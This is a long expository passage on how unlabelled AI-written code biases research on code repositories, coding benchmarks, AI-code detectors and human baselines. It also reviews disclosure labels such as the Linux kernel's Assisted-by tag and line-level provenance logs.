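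There is good evidence that AI-written code differs depending on how it is disclosed. Devin's disclosed work leans towards features in pull requests and towards fixes in direct commits. Findings on commit size differ too. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found AI code through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", and concluded that commits with AI code are smaller than human ones. Horikawa and colleagues found it through agents' signatures, and their Claude Code commits are larger than human-labelled ones, with a median of 60 changed lines against 21. The two studies also chose their human commits differently, but a pasted function is plainly a different kind of work from an agent's finished task.

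Developers' disclosures of AI use also change over time. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) classified 35,361 code comments that mention AI, dated from December 2022 to March 2026. The comments shifted from describing direct code generation towards describing conceptual help and improvements to existing code. Researchers who rely on such comments could therefore mistake a change in what developers choose to mention for a change in AI-written code.

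A large sample doesn't remove the bias caused by missing unsigned AI code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) draws on 6,699 repositories, but counts a commit as AI-authored only if the tool left an explicit trace in the Git metadata. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Developers might remove the trailer crediting the tool from careful work meant for a strict project, which would make unsigned code better than signed code, or they might remove it to hide careless work.

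### AI work in AIDev's human class

Explicit AI markers appear in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels human. *AgenTag* excludes generic co-author and sign-off trailers from that count. These trailers appear in 14.7% of the human-labelled pull requests, and counting them would have roughly tripled the estimate.

Ghaleb's classifier also rated 693 of the pull requests, or 10.5%, as more likely than not to be an agent's work. He treats that share as an upper bound, but it may be too low. Of the 334 pull requests with explicit markers of AI use, the classifier flagged about 130 and missed about 200. If it missed other AI work at the same rate and had no false positives, the true share would be about 27%. Some of its flags are surely wrong, so the true share is probably lower than that. A marker may also mean only that AI wrote the pull request's description.

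If these errors were unrelated to the outcome, an m of 0.05 to 0.27 would make the observed gap 5% to 27% smaller than the true gap. The dataset's agent pull requests end in July 2025, and human-labelled samples from later months could easily contain more AI work.

### Human-labelled commits since 2020

If unsigned AI work is common, human-labelled commits should have changed over the years. Horikawa and colleagues found that they did, in the 1,224 repositories with data for all three of their periods:

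| Human-labelled commits | March 2020 to June 2021 | September 2023 to December 2024 | June 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median words in message | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Median changed lines | 16 | 16 | 21 |

The changes are small but widespread. The researchers scored how consistently repositories moved in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score for changed lines per file rose from 0.03 between the first two periods to 0.74 between the last two. The score for message length rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

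Hidden AI use fits the timing of the change in code, which came with agents rather than with chatbots and code completion, but it doesn't explain everything. The most consistent change was the growing use of standard prefixes such as "fix:" in commit messages, which was well under way by 2023–24. Signed agent commits use these prefixes about as often as human commits in the same repositories, so the trend probably reflects project rules.

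People may also have picked up agents' habits, or asked an AI to describe changes they made by hand. Either could lengthen commit messages but would hardly add lines of code. Squash merging could increase both, because it combines several changes into one commit and often combines their messages too. Horikawa and colleagues did not filter out squashed commits. A researcher could test this explanation by separating out commits whose titles end in a pull-request number, GitHub's default for squash merges. If the other commits grew just as much, squash merging would not be the main cause.

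### Reverts and bug fixes in World of Code

Khosravani and Mockus compared agents' commits with human-labelled commits in the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of the human-labelled ones. The difference was larger for Aider (0.17% against 0.90%), but OpenHands' commits were reverted more often than the human-labelled ones (1.38% against 1.03%), so the data don't support any general claim about agents.

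The Claude Code result holds if labelling errors are random. If m is 0.3 and developers revert unsigned AI commits as often as signed ones, the true revert rate for human commits is 1.8%, and the gap is wider than the measured one. Unsigned AI commits would need a revert rate of 2.8%, two and a half times that of signed ones, to erase the gap. That is possible if people tend to hide AI's role in careless work. If m is 0.05, the rate would have to be 11%, which is hard to believe.

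The finding that Claude Code's commits fix bugs more often than human ones is weaker, for a reason unrelated to authorship labels. It relies on a search for bug-fixing words in commit messages, and Claude Code's messages are much longer, so they have more chances to include one. For the same change, Maya might write "Handle empty files" while Claude Code writes a paragraph that mentions a crash and a fix. In a check of 288 commits, the search had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.82, but its accuracy may differ between long and short messages. Comparing messages of similar length would help show whether the finding holds.

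Khosravani and Mockus also looked for signs that agents introduce bugs. For each human commit that fixed a bug, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had done so only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict, which they count as evidence against agents causing more defects. Unsigned agent commits matter little here if they are as common among the commits before bug fixes as among all commits. But people tend to return to files they have just edited, so a human commit would usually follow another human commit even if agents wrote just as many bugs. The measure also ignores bugs that an agent introduced and an agent later fixed. Khosravani and Mockus call this their weakest evidence, because the archive lacks many recent commits. A better baseline would be how often an agent's commit precedes a human commit that does not fix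 a bug.

### Tests and mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Of 48,563 signed agent commits, 22.7% added or changed test files, compared with 13.1% of the other commits. Among commits that touched tests, 35.7% of the agents' commits and 25.9% of the others added mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database. A test with too many mocks can pass when the real code would fail.

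A hand check of 500 signed commits found no errors, so f is close to zero. It is harder to estimate m, the share of unsigned commits that AI wrote, but its effect is limited. The true human rate would be highest if none of the unsigned AI commits touched a test. It would then be 13.1% divided by 1 − m, which reaches the agents' 22.7% only when m is 0.42. The finding that signed agents touch tests more often than people do therefore holds as long as AI wrote less than 42% of the unsigned commits. For mocks, the limit is 27% of the commits that touched tests.

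The broader claim that AI commits as a whole touch tests more often than human ones is much less secure. With an m of 0.3, there would be about 362,000 unsigned AI commits, more than seven for each signed one. If fewer than 12.3% of the unsigned commits touched tests, AI commits overall would touch tests less often than human ones. This could easily happen if much of the unsigned work is short completions.

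The gap between agents and others in the use of mocks also varies with the number of agent commits in a repository. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits with mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In the 282 with 10 to 49 agent commits, the figures were 27% and 24%, a difference Hora and Robbes consider negligible.

### Repairs

Ghaleb advises researchers to validate their labels, report contamination as a limitation, or use data from before agents existed. Sufficiently old data bring m close to zero, but they also miss everything else that has changed since.

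Mao and colleagues tried to keep unsigned AI code out of their human sample by taking human code only from a stable period before each repository's first known AI commit. They compared it with AI code from the same repository and in the same language, from a nearby folder and of similar length where possible. They found mostly small structural differences, and the code checker CodeQL gave fewer warnings for the AI code (10.0 per thousand lines, against 13.6). Unsigned AI code could still have entered the human sample, because a repository may contain AI commits earlier than the first known one. In a check of 100 functions labelled AI, the evidence supported the label for 87. If the other 13 were human-written and the errors were random, the true differences between AI and human functions would be about 15% larger than the measured ones.

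Their finding that AI code contains more comments is also hard to trust, because they collected the AI code by searching for comments that mention AI. Every AI file in the sample therefore had at least one comment, while human files could have none.

Horikawa and colleagues instead recommend comparing agents with human-labelled commits from the same repositories and period. This removes most of the effect of changing habits and workflow, but leaves hidden AI work in the human group. A careful study could report both comparisons. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, Claude Code's median commit is 39 lines larger than the human-labelled median for 2025–26 and 44 lines larger than the median for 2020–21. If hidden AI use has raised the recent median, and people's own commits haven't become smaller, the true gap is between 39 and 44 lines.

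Researchers can also correct the observed gap by dividing it by 1 − m − f, but the result is only as accurate as the estimate of m. If the observed gap is 6 and f is 0.1, the corrected gap is 7.5 when m is 0.1, 10 when m is 0.3, and 15 when m is 0.5. Nobody has measured m well for 2026, and the correction also assumes that signed and unsigned AI code are alike.

Reporting bounds is a more honest approach. Denteh and Kédagni recommend publishing the ordinary estimate together with the range of true effects that plausible error rates allow. They also derive bounds from several sources that label the same population with different error rates, without assuming what those rates are. For commits, the sources might be trailers and developers' own reports. Bounds can be too wide to be useful. They would be for reverts, because a small number of unsigned commits that were later reverted could flip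 the result. Readers would still learn which findings depend on the labels.

The most direct fix is to watch consenting developers work. Hora and Robbes describe an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks. The developers estimated that Cursor had made them 20% more productive, but tasks actually took 19% longer. The experiment used early-2025 tools, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. A commit history could not have revealed the discrepancy, since it doesn't record how long anyone worked. Such studies are too small to describe GitHub as a whole, but they could test whether unsigned AI code resembles signed AI code, an assumption the correction formula depends on.

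## Benchmarks that treat repository code as human work

Tests of AI models also depend on code presumed to be written by people. A benchmark may use a developer's merged change as its reference solution. A test of AI-code detection needs both human and AI examples, and some comparisons measure a model against people's scores or working times. Undisclosed AI work can distort all three, though it sometimes makes no difference.

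### Reference patches from pull requests

SWE-bench, published in October 2023, became the model for later benchmarks drawn from real projects. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025). Each task combines a snapshot of the code, the text of a reported issue and the fix developers submitted.

If Maya's crash on empty files became such a task, the benchmark would split her merged pull request into a solution patch and a test patch, both of which an agent had written. A model would get the old code and the issue, but neither patch. Its answer would count as correct if the new test, which failed on the old code, now passed and the older tests still passed.

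That is very unlikely for SWE-bench itself, whose pull requests predate today's coding agents, although a few may contain Copilot completions. Newer benchmarks use more recent pull requests, because models may have seen the old answers in training:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Up to 2023 |
| SWE-bench-Live, first release | 1,319 | January 2024 to April 2025 |
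| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 2014 to 2025 |
| SWE-bench-Live, other languages | 1,077 | July–August 2025; March–April and July–August 2026 |

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) require, among other things, a permissive licence, a resolved issue, a merged pull request that changes both code and tests, and no more than 15 changed files. For the newest SWE-bench-Live tasks, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RepoLaunch*, use a language model to drop unreliable issue descriptions, build each project, and keep tasks with a test that passes only after the fix. None of these steps checks who wrote the change, so an agent's pull request could qualify.

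Nobody seems to have published a count of AI signatures in these tasks. If signatures were as common in them as in commits to the most-depended-on packages, 5 of the 1,077 tasks would have one at the August 2025 rate (0.48%), and 57 would at the July 2026 rate (5.32%). The true number may be higher because the filters require tests, and signed agent commits touch tests more often than other commits do. At the rates Hora and Robbes found, keeping only commits with tests would raise the signed share from 5.3% to 8.9%, or about 96 tasks. These figures don't include unsigned AI work.

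A real count would be easy, since every task comes from a public pull request. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) applied 14 signature rules to every commit in 339,196 pull requests, and the same rules would work on a benchmark. SWE-rebench's leaderboard, which had 860 tasks in June 2026, would be a good place to start. The task list in *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a task from the repository of OpenHands, a coding agent.

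Some code review benchmarks do check authorship. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses engineers' review comments as its reference answers, so it checks reviewers' accounts against a list of AI tools and drops any pull request where AI wrote more than 30% of the comments. This filter is needed because agents often review code without people. In the repositories studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 53% of the reviewed pull requests by people had only agents as reviewers. But an account check misses comments that engineers pasted from a chatbot, and it doesn't cover the author of the patch.

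### When the author of a test matters

SWE-bench and its successors grade a model's fix by running tests, not by comparing it with the reference patch. If the tests check only the behaviour that the issue describes, any correct fix passes, and whether a person or an agent wrote the reference patch does not affect the grade.

Many tests check more than whether a fix works. Badertdinov (2026), in a talk on SWE-rebench, explains that developers often write tests after the fix, so the tests can depend on its details. A test may require the exact words of an error message when other words would do. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, also found tests that call functions by names the issue never mentions. They flagged tasks with this and similar defects, and the flagged tasks were much harder. Google's Gemini model solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts,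 but only 4% of the flagged ones.

An AI-written test of this kind could favour models from the same family. Suppose Maya's agent wrote the error message "Input file is empty" and a test that looks for those words. A related model might well use the same words more often than an unrelated one would. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks had such tests, and the related model matched the wording in 40% of them and the unrelated model in 20%, the related model would score two percentage points higher without being any better at programming. SWE-rebench V2 partly addresses this by listing the function names and signatures that the tests use, but that doesn't help with error messages.

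The closest evidence comes from *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark with tasks openly written by three language models. *DevBench* tested whether models did better on tasks from their own family and found a small effect that was not statistically significant. Model rankings were also very similar across the three generators' tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91. These results are mildly reassuring, but the generators (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) are much older than today's agents, and people reviewed the tasks. Tests that an agent wrote for its own fix in a real project may be more closely tied to that fix.

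AI-written fixes could also change which tasks a benchmark contains, even if every test is fair. An issue becomes a task only if somebody merged a fix, so the benchmark includes issues an agent solved but leaves out those it failed at and nobody else fixed. If 10% of tasks came from agents' successes, and a model solved 80% of those and 40% of the rest, it would score 44% instead of 40%. The effect would probably be largest for models related to the agent.

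Authorship matters most when a benchmark scores an answer by its textual similarity to the reference, since a related model may write more similar code. It matters least when the reference cancels out. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed and memory use of their code, openly uses the best AI-written solutions as references because its builders found no human set that fitted all the problems. Claude Fable 5.1 supplied 12% of the references for one of its two competitions. That doesn't bias comparisons between two models, because the running time of the reference appears in both ratios:

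(time of A / time of reference) ÷ (time of B / time of reference) = time of A / time of B

The drawback is that a ratio of 1 means "as good as the best AI solution", so the ratio doesn't measure how the model compares with people.

Researchers could measure family bias in SWE-bench-style tasks by comparing how models do when the reference solution is signed by a model from their own family and when it is signed by one from another family. But with 57 signed tasks, a pass rate would have a standard error of about six points, too large to detect a two-point advantage. In a better experiment, a person and agents from two or three families would each write a fix and tests for the same several hundred issues. Researchers could then grade the same answers with each set of tests. If Claude models gained on the others only under Claude's tests, the tests would be the cause of the gain.

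### Test leakage is a separate problem

In ordinary test leakage, a model has already seen the answers in training, whoever wrote them. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 benchmarks with StarCoder's training data and counted an item as leaked if the data contained an identical or equivalent copy. On average, 4.8% of the items in Python benchmarks had leaked, compared with 10.6% in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers had checked. Leakage can inflate scores a lot. On the APPS benchmark, a StarCoder model's success rate was 4.9 times higher on leaked items than on the others.

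Exposure to part of a benchmark item may not inflate a model's score. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, found that large models' scores rose only if the training data contained the question and its answer together. Training on only one of them, or on both in separate places, had no effect.

Recent tasks reduce leakage but make it harder to know who wrote the reference solution. People wrote nearly all of SWE-bench's 2023 answers, but those answers have been public long enough for current models to have trained on them. A pull request from August 2026 is new to a model trained in June, but an agent may have written it. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) call *The Heap*, their collection of 38.7 million files, "contamination-free" because they flag every file that also appears in several well-known training sets. They don't check for AI authorship,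 and the repositories date from as late as August 2024, three years after Copilot's preview.

AI-written references could also cause false positives in checks for leakage. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) gives a model the same task in separate sessions, assuming that memorised answers will be the same each time and reasoned ones will vary. *SWE Atlas* (2026) looks for answers that nearly match the reference. If Claude wrote the reference, a newer Claude model might write almost the same fix every time because of a shared coding style, and both checks would wrongly suggest that it had memorised the answer. Such matches were not common in *SWE Atlas*. On test-writing tasks, successful answers typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference. Splitting that figure by the model family that wrote the reference would show whether related models write similar code.

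*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) avoids published answers altogether by using 100 tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark about codebases they know. This deals well with leakage, but an engineer can use an agent to write a benchmark task as easily as a pull request, so commissioned tasks are not necessarily written by humans.

### The human class in detection tests

The safest human examples for a detector test date from before AI assistants, like the 2018 functions that Daniotti and colleagues used. But the detector may learn to recognise the period instead of the author. If all the human examples are from 2018 and the AI ones use language features introduced in 2023, a program that looks only for those features could get a near-perfect score. On a current repository, it would flag human code that uses those features as AI-written.

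Recent code avoids this problem, but the human label is less certain. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* labels 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026, and calls its human class "human (no agent trace found)", an unusually accurate name. Its "silent-agent" class contains pull requests opened by developers or bots in which at least one commit has an agent's signature. That name is easy to misread, and Khosravani and Mockus use "silent" differently, for agents that leave no distinguishing marker.

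Removing bot accounts does little to remove AI-written code from the recent code that a benchmark labels human. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined vLLM and SGLang, two projects that make software for running language models. Bots had opened only 31 of vLLM's 18,213 merged pull requests and 1 of SGLang's 14,830. The study concludes that people were responsible for nearly all of a 21-fold increase in vLLM's output. The data don't support this, because Claude Code normally works through a developer's account, so its pull requests would count as human.

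Checking by hand is more thorough but has the same limit. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pull requests from its human baseline. Bots had opened 35 of them, another 30 had empty descriptions, and 26 needed manual review. The paper acknowledges that no such check can find AI help that a developer used locally without leaving a trace.

A benchmark can also rank detectors in the wrong order, because it counts a false alarm whenever a detector flags AI-written code that is mislabeled as human. A detector that had learned to classify such code as human could outscore a better one that flagged it correctly.

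A sensible test would use both old and recent code credited to humans and report the results separately. If a detector flagged 5% of a project's code from 2020 as AI-written and 20% from 2026, the difference could come from hidden AI use, changes in style, or both. Telling these causes apart would require new code written under observation.

### Human scores and working times

Studies that compare the quality of human and AI code also depend on the human label being correct. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) has AI write a new version of each human function from its description, much as Daniotti and colleagues did for their training data, and compares the quality of the two versions. If AI wrote 20% of the functions labeled human, a fifth of the pairs would compare AI with AI, and the measured gap would be about a fifth smaller than the true one.

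*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares the security of C++ programs written by humans and by models. The human programs come from CodeContests, a 2021 collection of contest problems. The researchers chose it because it predates widely available AI assistants and includes human solutions to the same tasks they gave the models. They note that newer collections designed to avoid leakage, such as LiveCodeBench, lack human solutions. The human baseline is therefore unlikely to contain much AI-written code, but the models may have been trained on it.

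Human patches can also set the standard for AI ones. The AI evaluation research group METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 of the original human patches. Projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR reports the AI results as a percentage of that rate, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

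METR's baseline is sound because the human patches are old. If the study were repeated with patches from 2026, AI might have written 30% of the baseline patches. If maintainers accepted 48% of those AI patches, the baseline acceptance rate would fall to 62%, and the same model's score would rise to 55%.

Human scores are more reliable in some programming contests than in others. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with contestants on three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. The average contestant scored 37 to 38 points out of 100 on each problem, while the model's average ranged from 25 to 67. Olympiad contestants work under supervision, so secret AI use is unlikely to have affected their scores much. The model did worse on newer problems, which could be a sign that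 older ones had leaked into its training data.

The results of an unsupervised online contest are easier to distort. Suppose a model would beat 90% of entrants who work without AI, but 10% of all entrants secretly submit AI answers at least as good as the model's. The model would then beat only 81% of the field, and its reported rank would understate how it compares with people.

Working times are harder to correct because the error could go in either direction. If a task takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes with an agent, and half the volunteers secretly use one, the average "human" time is 40 minutes. But in Becker and colleagues' experiment with early-2025 tools, AI made experienced developers slower, so secret use there would have made the human times too long. SWE-bench Verified avoids this problem because its difficulty labels are estimates of how long a fix would take, not measured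 times. A timed study could measure the effect by recording volunteers' screens, or by comparing people who work on supervised machines without AI with people who only promise not to use it.

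## Labels and watermarks that record AI origin

Researchers can record the screens of a few dozen volunteers, but not of everyone who uses GitHub. They and corpus builders would have to guess far less about the origin of code if coding agents labelled their work when they committed it and the labels stayed with the code. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record attribution at commit time, because later detection can't recover a signature that somebody has removed. Several kinds of label already exist, but most can be lost during ordinary handling of the code.

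### One change from the editor to the corpus

Suppose Maya's agent adds a trailer to its commit, a program on her laptop logs which lines it wrote, and Git signs the commit with her key. The table also includes the case where the agent commits under its own account:

| Step | Trailer | Agent's account as author | Line-level log | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits eleven lines | Present | Present | Eleven lines | Present |
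| Maya rewrites four of them in a second commit | On the first commit only | On the first commit only | Seven lines | One per commit |
| She rebases the branch | Survives | Survives | Needs a tool to move it | Lost unless she signs again |
| The maintainer squashes it on GitHub | Survives if he keeps the messages | Only one author remains | Needs a tool on the server | GitHub's replaces hers |
| Somebody copies the file to another repository | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
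| A crawler takes the current files | Not collected | Not collected | Not collected | Not collected |

Rebasing re-creates a branch's commits on top of newer code and gives each one a new ID. Git copies the author and the message, so a trailer at the end of the message that records AI use survives. Logs of which lines AI wrote are often stored in Git notes, which are pieces of text attached to a commit's ID. Git moves these notes to the new commits only if the developer has configured it to. GitHub performs squash merges on its own servers, where a program on a developer's laptop can't monitor them.

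All four labels are attached to the commit, so copying a file loses them. A snapshot crawl like The Stack v3 therefore loses the labels on every file it collects. To recover them, a corpus builder has to fetch each repository's history. Git notes also have to be requested explicitly because an ordinary clone leaves them out, which is why the count of AI markers in the most-depended-on packages did not include them.

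Commit trailers are the easiest label to use, but the search has to cover several formats. In one year, 269 of the 731 commits to go-git, a Git library written in Go, had a valid AI marker. Only 12 of the 269 named an agent as author or a known AI tool as co-author. Most of the others had `Assisted-By:` trailers or a tool's own attribution line. Developers also use `Assisted-By:` to thank people, so the search must check the name that follows.

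### The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag

The best-documented attempt to make such a trailer compulsory comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In 2025, its developers argued about what AI use to disclose. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, Sasha Levin asked whether code completion counted, and another developer, Rostedt, suggested disclosing whenever "AI creates any algorithm for you". Levin first credited a model with the kernel's existing `Co-developed-by` tag, which is a poor fit because the kernel also requires a `Signed-off-by` line from every co-developer. David Hildenbrand suggested a new tag, such as `Assisted-by`.

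The resulting policy shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Levin had promised to write the rules down without committing to enforce them. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add `Signed-off-by`, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The human must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Contributions made with AI help "should" have an `Assisted-by` tag, and the documentation tells agents to add one when they fix a bug.

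At first, the kernel's patch-checking script, `checkpatch.pl`, didn't recognise the tag, so contributors who complied got reports of a non-standard signature and an invalid e-mail address. Levin (2026) submitted a correction in March.

The original format named the agent and the model version, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. In July, Christian Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, objected that this gave AI companies free advertising in the Git history and served no clear purpose. He preferred to drop disclosure but proposed `Assisted-by: LLM` as a compromise, and the final version of his patch went into the documentation. Reviewers can still see from the shorter tag that an LLM was used, but a company building a training corpus can no longer use the tag to find and remove its own models' output. That output is the material closest to the closed loops in the model-collapse experiments.

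Jeff Layton then proposed removing the requirement, in a message quoted by Pinchart (2026). He argued that many people ignored it, that it advertised proprietary products and that nobody had explained what the data were for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, disagreed. He wanted a signal that somebody had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly. If a contributor lied when asked, he said, "that's on them".

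Hildenbrand (2026) found the tag too weak a signal for that. Without it, he wrote, he didn't know whether or how a contributor had used a model, and with it he still didn't know how. In an exchange with Brauner, another developer suggested adding a comment to the tag, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Such comments would help a corpus builder a great deal, since a model may have translated the commit message without writing any of the code.

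### Why the kernel gave up on the tag

At their annual summit in Prague on October 8, 2026, the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to deprecate the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on LWN's account of the meeting, reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 non-merge commits in the Linux 7.3 cycle carried the tag, or about 10%. In July, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, had counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5%. The share roughly doubled while developers debated whether to abolish the rule. The shorter tag may have made developers more likely to include it, or AI use may have grown.

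Nobody knows the true compliance rate, because nobody knows how many patches AI helped with. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the summit that about 90% of contributors now use language models, but they don't use them for every patch. If AI helped with half of the patches, compliance was 20%, and 44% of the untagged patches also involved AI. A researcher who labelled untagged patches "human" would then be little better off than without the rule. If AI helped with only 15% of the patches, compliance was 68% and the tag was quite informative.

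According to Linux Stans, some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it and stayed silent, partly for fear of a backlash. Few maintainers asked about AI use. These are the maintainers' impressions, not survey results, but they fit the doubts Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, had expressed. In January, he argued that documentation wouldn't stop low-quality AI patches because the people who send them don't label them.

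Levin's patch to remove the requirement also deletes the tag from `checkpatch.pl`. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supports the removal, but the patch had not been merged by October 16. The kernel's documentation on generated content stays as it is, and contributors remain responsible for what they submit.

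Maintainers want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's report that the summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the e-mail that introduces a series of patches. This helps reviewers, who need the information when the patch arrives, but not people who study the code later, because Git doesn't store the cover letter as part of the commits. Some kernel commits record the ID of the original e-mail, so a corpus builder could look it up in the mailing-list archive and read what the contributor wrote about AI. But that would mean interpreting free text in thousands of e-mails, whereas one search would find tagged commits.

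By November, Torvalds no longer thought AI use worth pointing out. When he announced a test release of Linux 7.4, he wrote that AI fixes had driven much of the recent work and that "we can just take it for granted". Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) notes that he didn't identify which patches or which tools. The kernel is therefore likely to become a large source of AI-assisted code under human names.

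### Bans and disclosure rules elsewhere

Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, says that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions and that the kernel is an exception, but she gives no count. Her claim may be true of well-known projects with a written policy. However, GitHub has hundreds of millions of repositories, and most of them probably have no rule on AI contributions.

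Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, and QEMU, a program that emulates computers, decided in June 2025 to decline them. Fedora, another distribution, decided in October 2025 to require contributors to disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from a tool. It mostly leaves other uses to their judgement. Some large projects are still deciding. At KDE, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, a discussion of proposed restrictions became so heated in September 2026 that moderators issued warnings, according to Slashdot's *KDE and GNOME Developers Ponder How to Handle AI-Generated Contributions* (2026).

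No one seems to have measured how well contributors obey a ban on AI-written code. A search for signatures would find only contributors who broke the rule and forgot to hide it, and detectors are too inaccurate to find the rest. A ban probably reduces AI-written code, because many contributors follow rules they could easily break. A corpus builder could therefore treat recent code from a project with a ban as somewhat more likely to be human-written than other recent code. A date before Copilot's preview in 2021 is much stronger evidence that a person wrote the code.

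### Objections to disclosure

Torvalds's main objection is that kernel maintainers should care whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they use. He sarcastically told Laurent Pinchart, who wanted some way to keep expectations about AI clear, to stop using compilers and write in assembler. His argument is reasonable for accepting patches but works less well for training data. Programmers seldom commit a compiler's output as source code, and when they do, corpus filters are designed to remove generated files. But programmers do commit a language model's output as source, and the filters keep it.

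Stigma is a harder objection to answer. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and worried that a compulsory tag might scare them away from the tools. A project can reduce this problem by promising to review labelled and unlabelled patches by the same standard, but then it gives up the use Kroah-Hartman wanted for the label. A label recorded only for statistics, and hidden from reviewers until after the merge, would avoid the conflict, but none of the kernel proposals took that form.

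A project could easily address the complaint about free advertising by using neutral codes for models. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), pointed out that some developers use unreleased products whose names may be confidential. For those products, the tag could allow "unreleased model" in place of a name.

Developers also complained that the threshold for the tag was unclear. One replied on the mailing list to ask how much assistance required it, and listed cases, starting with a whole patch generated from a single prompt. Any single threshold will suit some users and not others. Recording the kind of help, such as "wrote the code", "wrote the tests" or "edited the message", would let each reader apply her own threshold, but would be more work for the contributor. An agent could fill in most of this automatically, unless the developer had pasted the work in from somewhere else.

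LPAR makes the opposite complaint, that dropping the tag will hide which defects came from AI and make the kernel's copyright impossible to enforce in the United States. The first point is partly right, but so many AI-assisted patches were already untagged that a comparison of defect rates would have been unreliable anyway. The second goes too far, because developers wrote most of the kernel before capable AI tools existed, and a missing label on a new patch doesn't cancel the copyright in older code. The US Copyright Office does, however, ask people who register a work to claim only the human-written parts.

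### Logs of individual lines

A line-level log can show that Maya rewrote four of the agent's eleven lines, which a commit trailer can't. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, has the agent report its edits as it makes them. Git AI compares the file before and after each edit, credits the difference to the agent, and counts any changes made between the agent's edits as human work. When the code is committed, it writes the line numbers of the agent's surviving lines to a Git note under `refs/notes/ai`.

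For Maya's fix, the log would show that the agent wrote seven of the eleven lines, or 64%. A corpus builder could apply any threshold to that percentage, which isn't possible with a trailer. The builder could also remove only those seven lines, or give them less weight in training.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* is an open specification for records of AI origin. Any tool can read or write these records, which can identify the model used for a file or a range of lines and link to the conversation that produced the code. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* explains that this data format is separate from the dashboard in Cursor's own product, which reports the AI share of committed code. The specification doesn't set where tools store the records, and tools already differ. The agent-trace command-line tool keeps them in the developer's home directory and can share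 them through Git notes under `refs/notes/agent-trace`. A crawler would have to look in each tool's location, and would find nothing if the developer never shared the records.

Another tool, agentdiff, identifies each record by its own random number instead of the commit's ID. According to a comment in its source code, this lets the record survive squashing, rebasing and copying a commit to another branch. The record does survive, but its line numbers may become wrong. If the agent wrote lines 40 to 50 and a squash merge combines the change with ten new lines at the top of the file, the agent's lines are now 50 to 60. Unless a program recalculates the ranges, the log will attribute somebody else's code to the agent.

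Adoption appears to be low. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks put the format in the "Assess" category of its technology guide and reported early interest from teams that needed better traceability. There seems to be no published count of public repositories with line-level records. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) presents the format as a way to address the limits of `git blame`, Git's command for finding who last changed a line. Because this need arises inside companies, most of the records may stay in private repositories, which public crawls can't reach.

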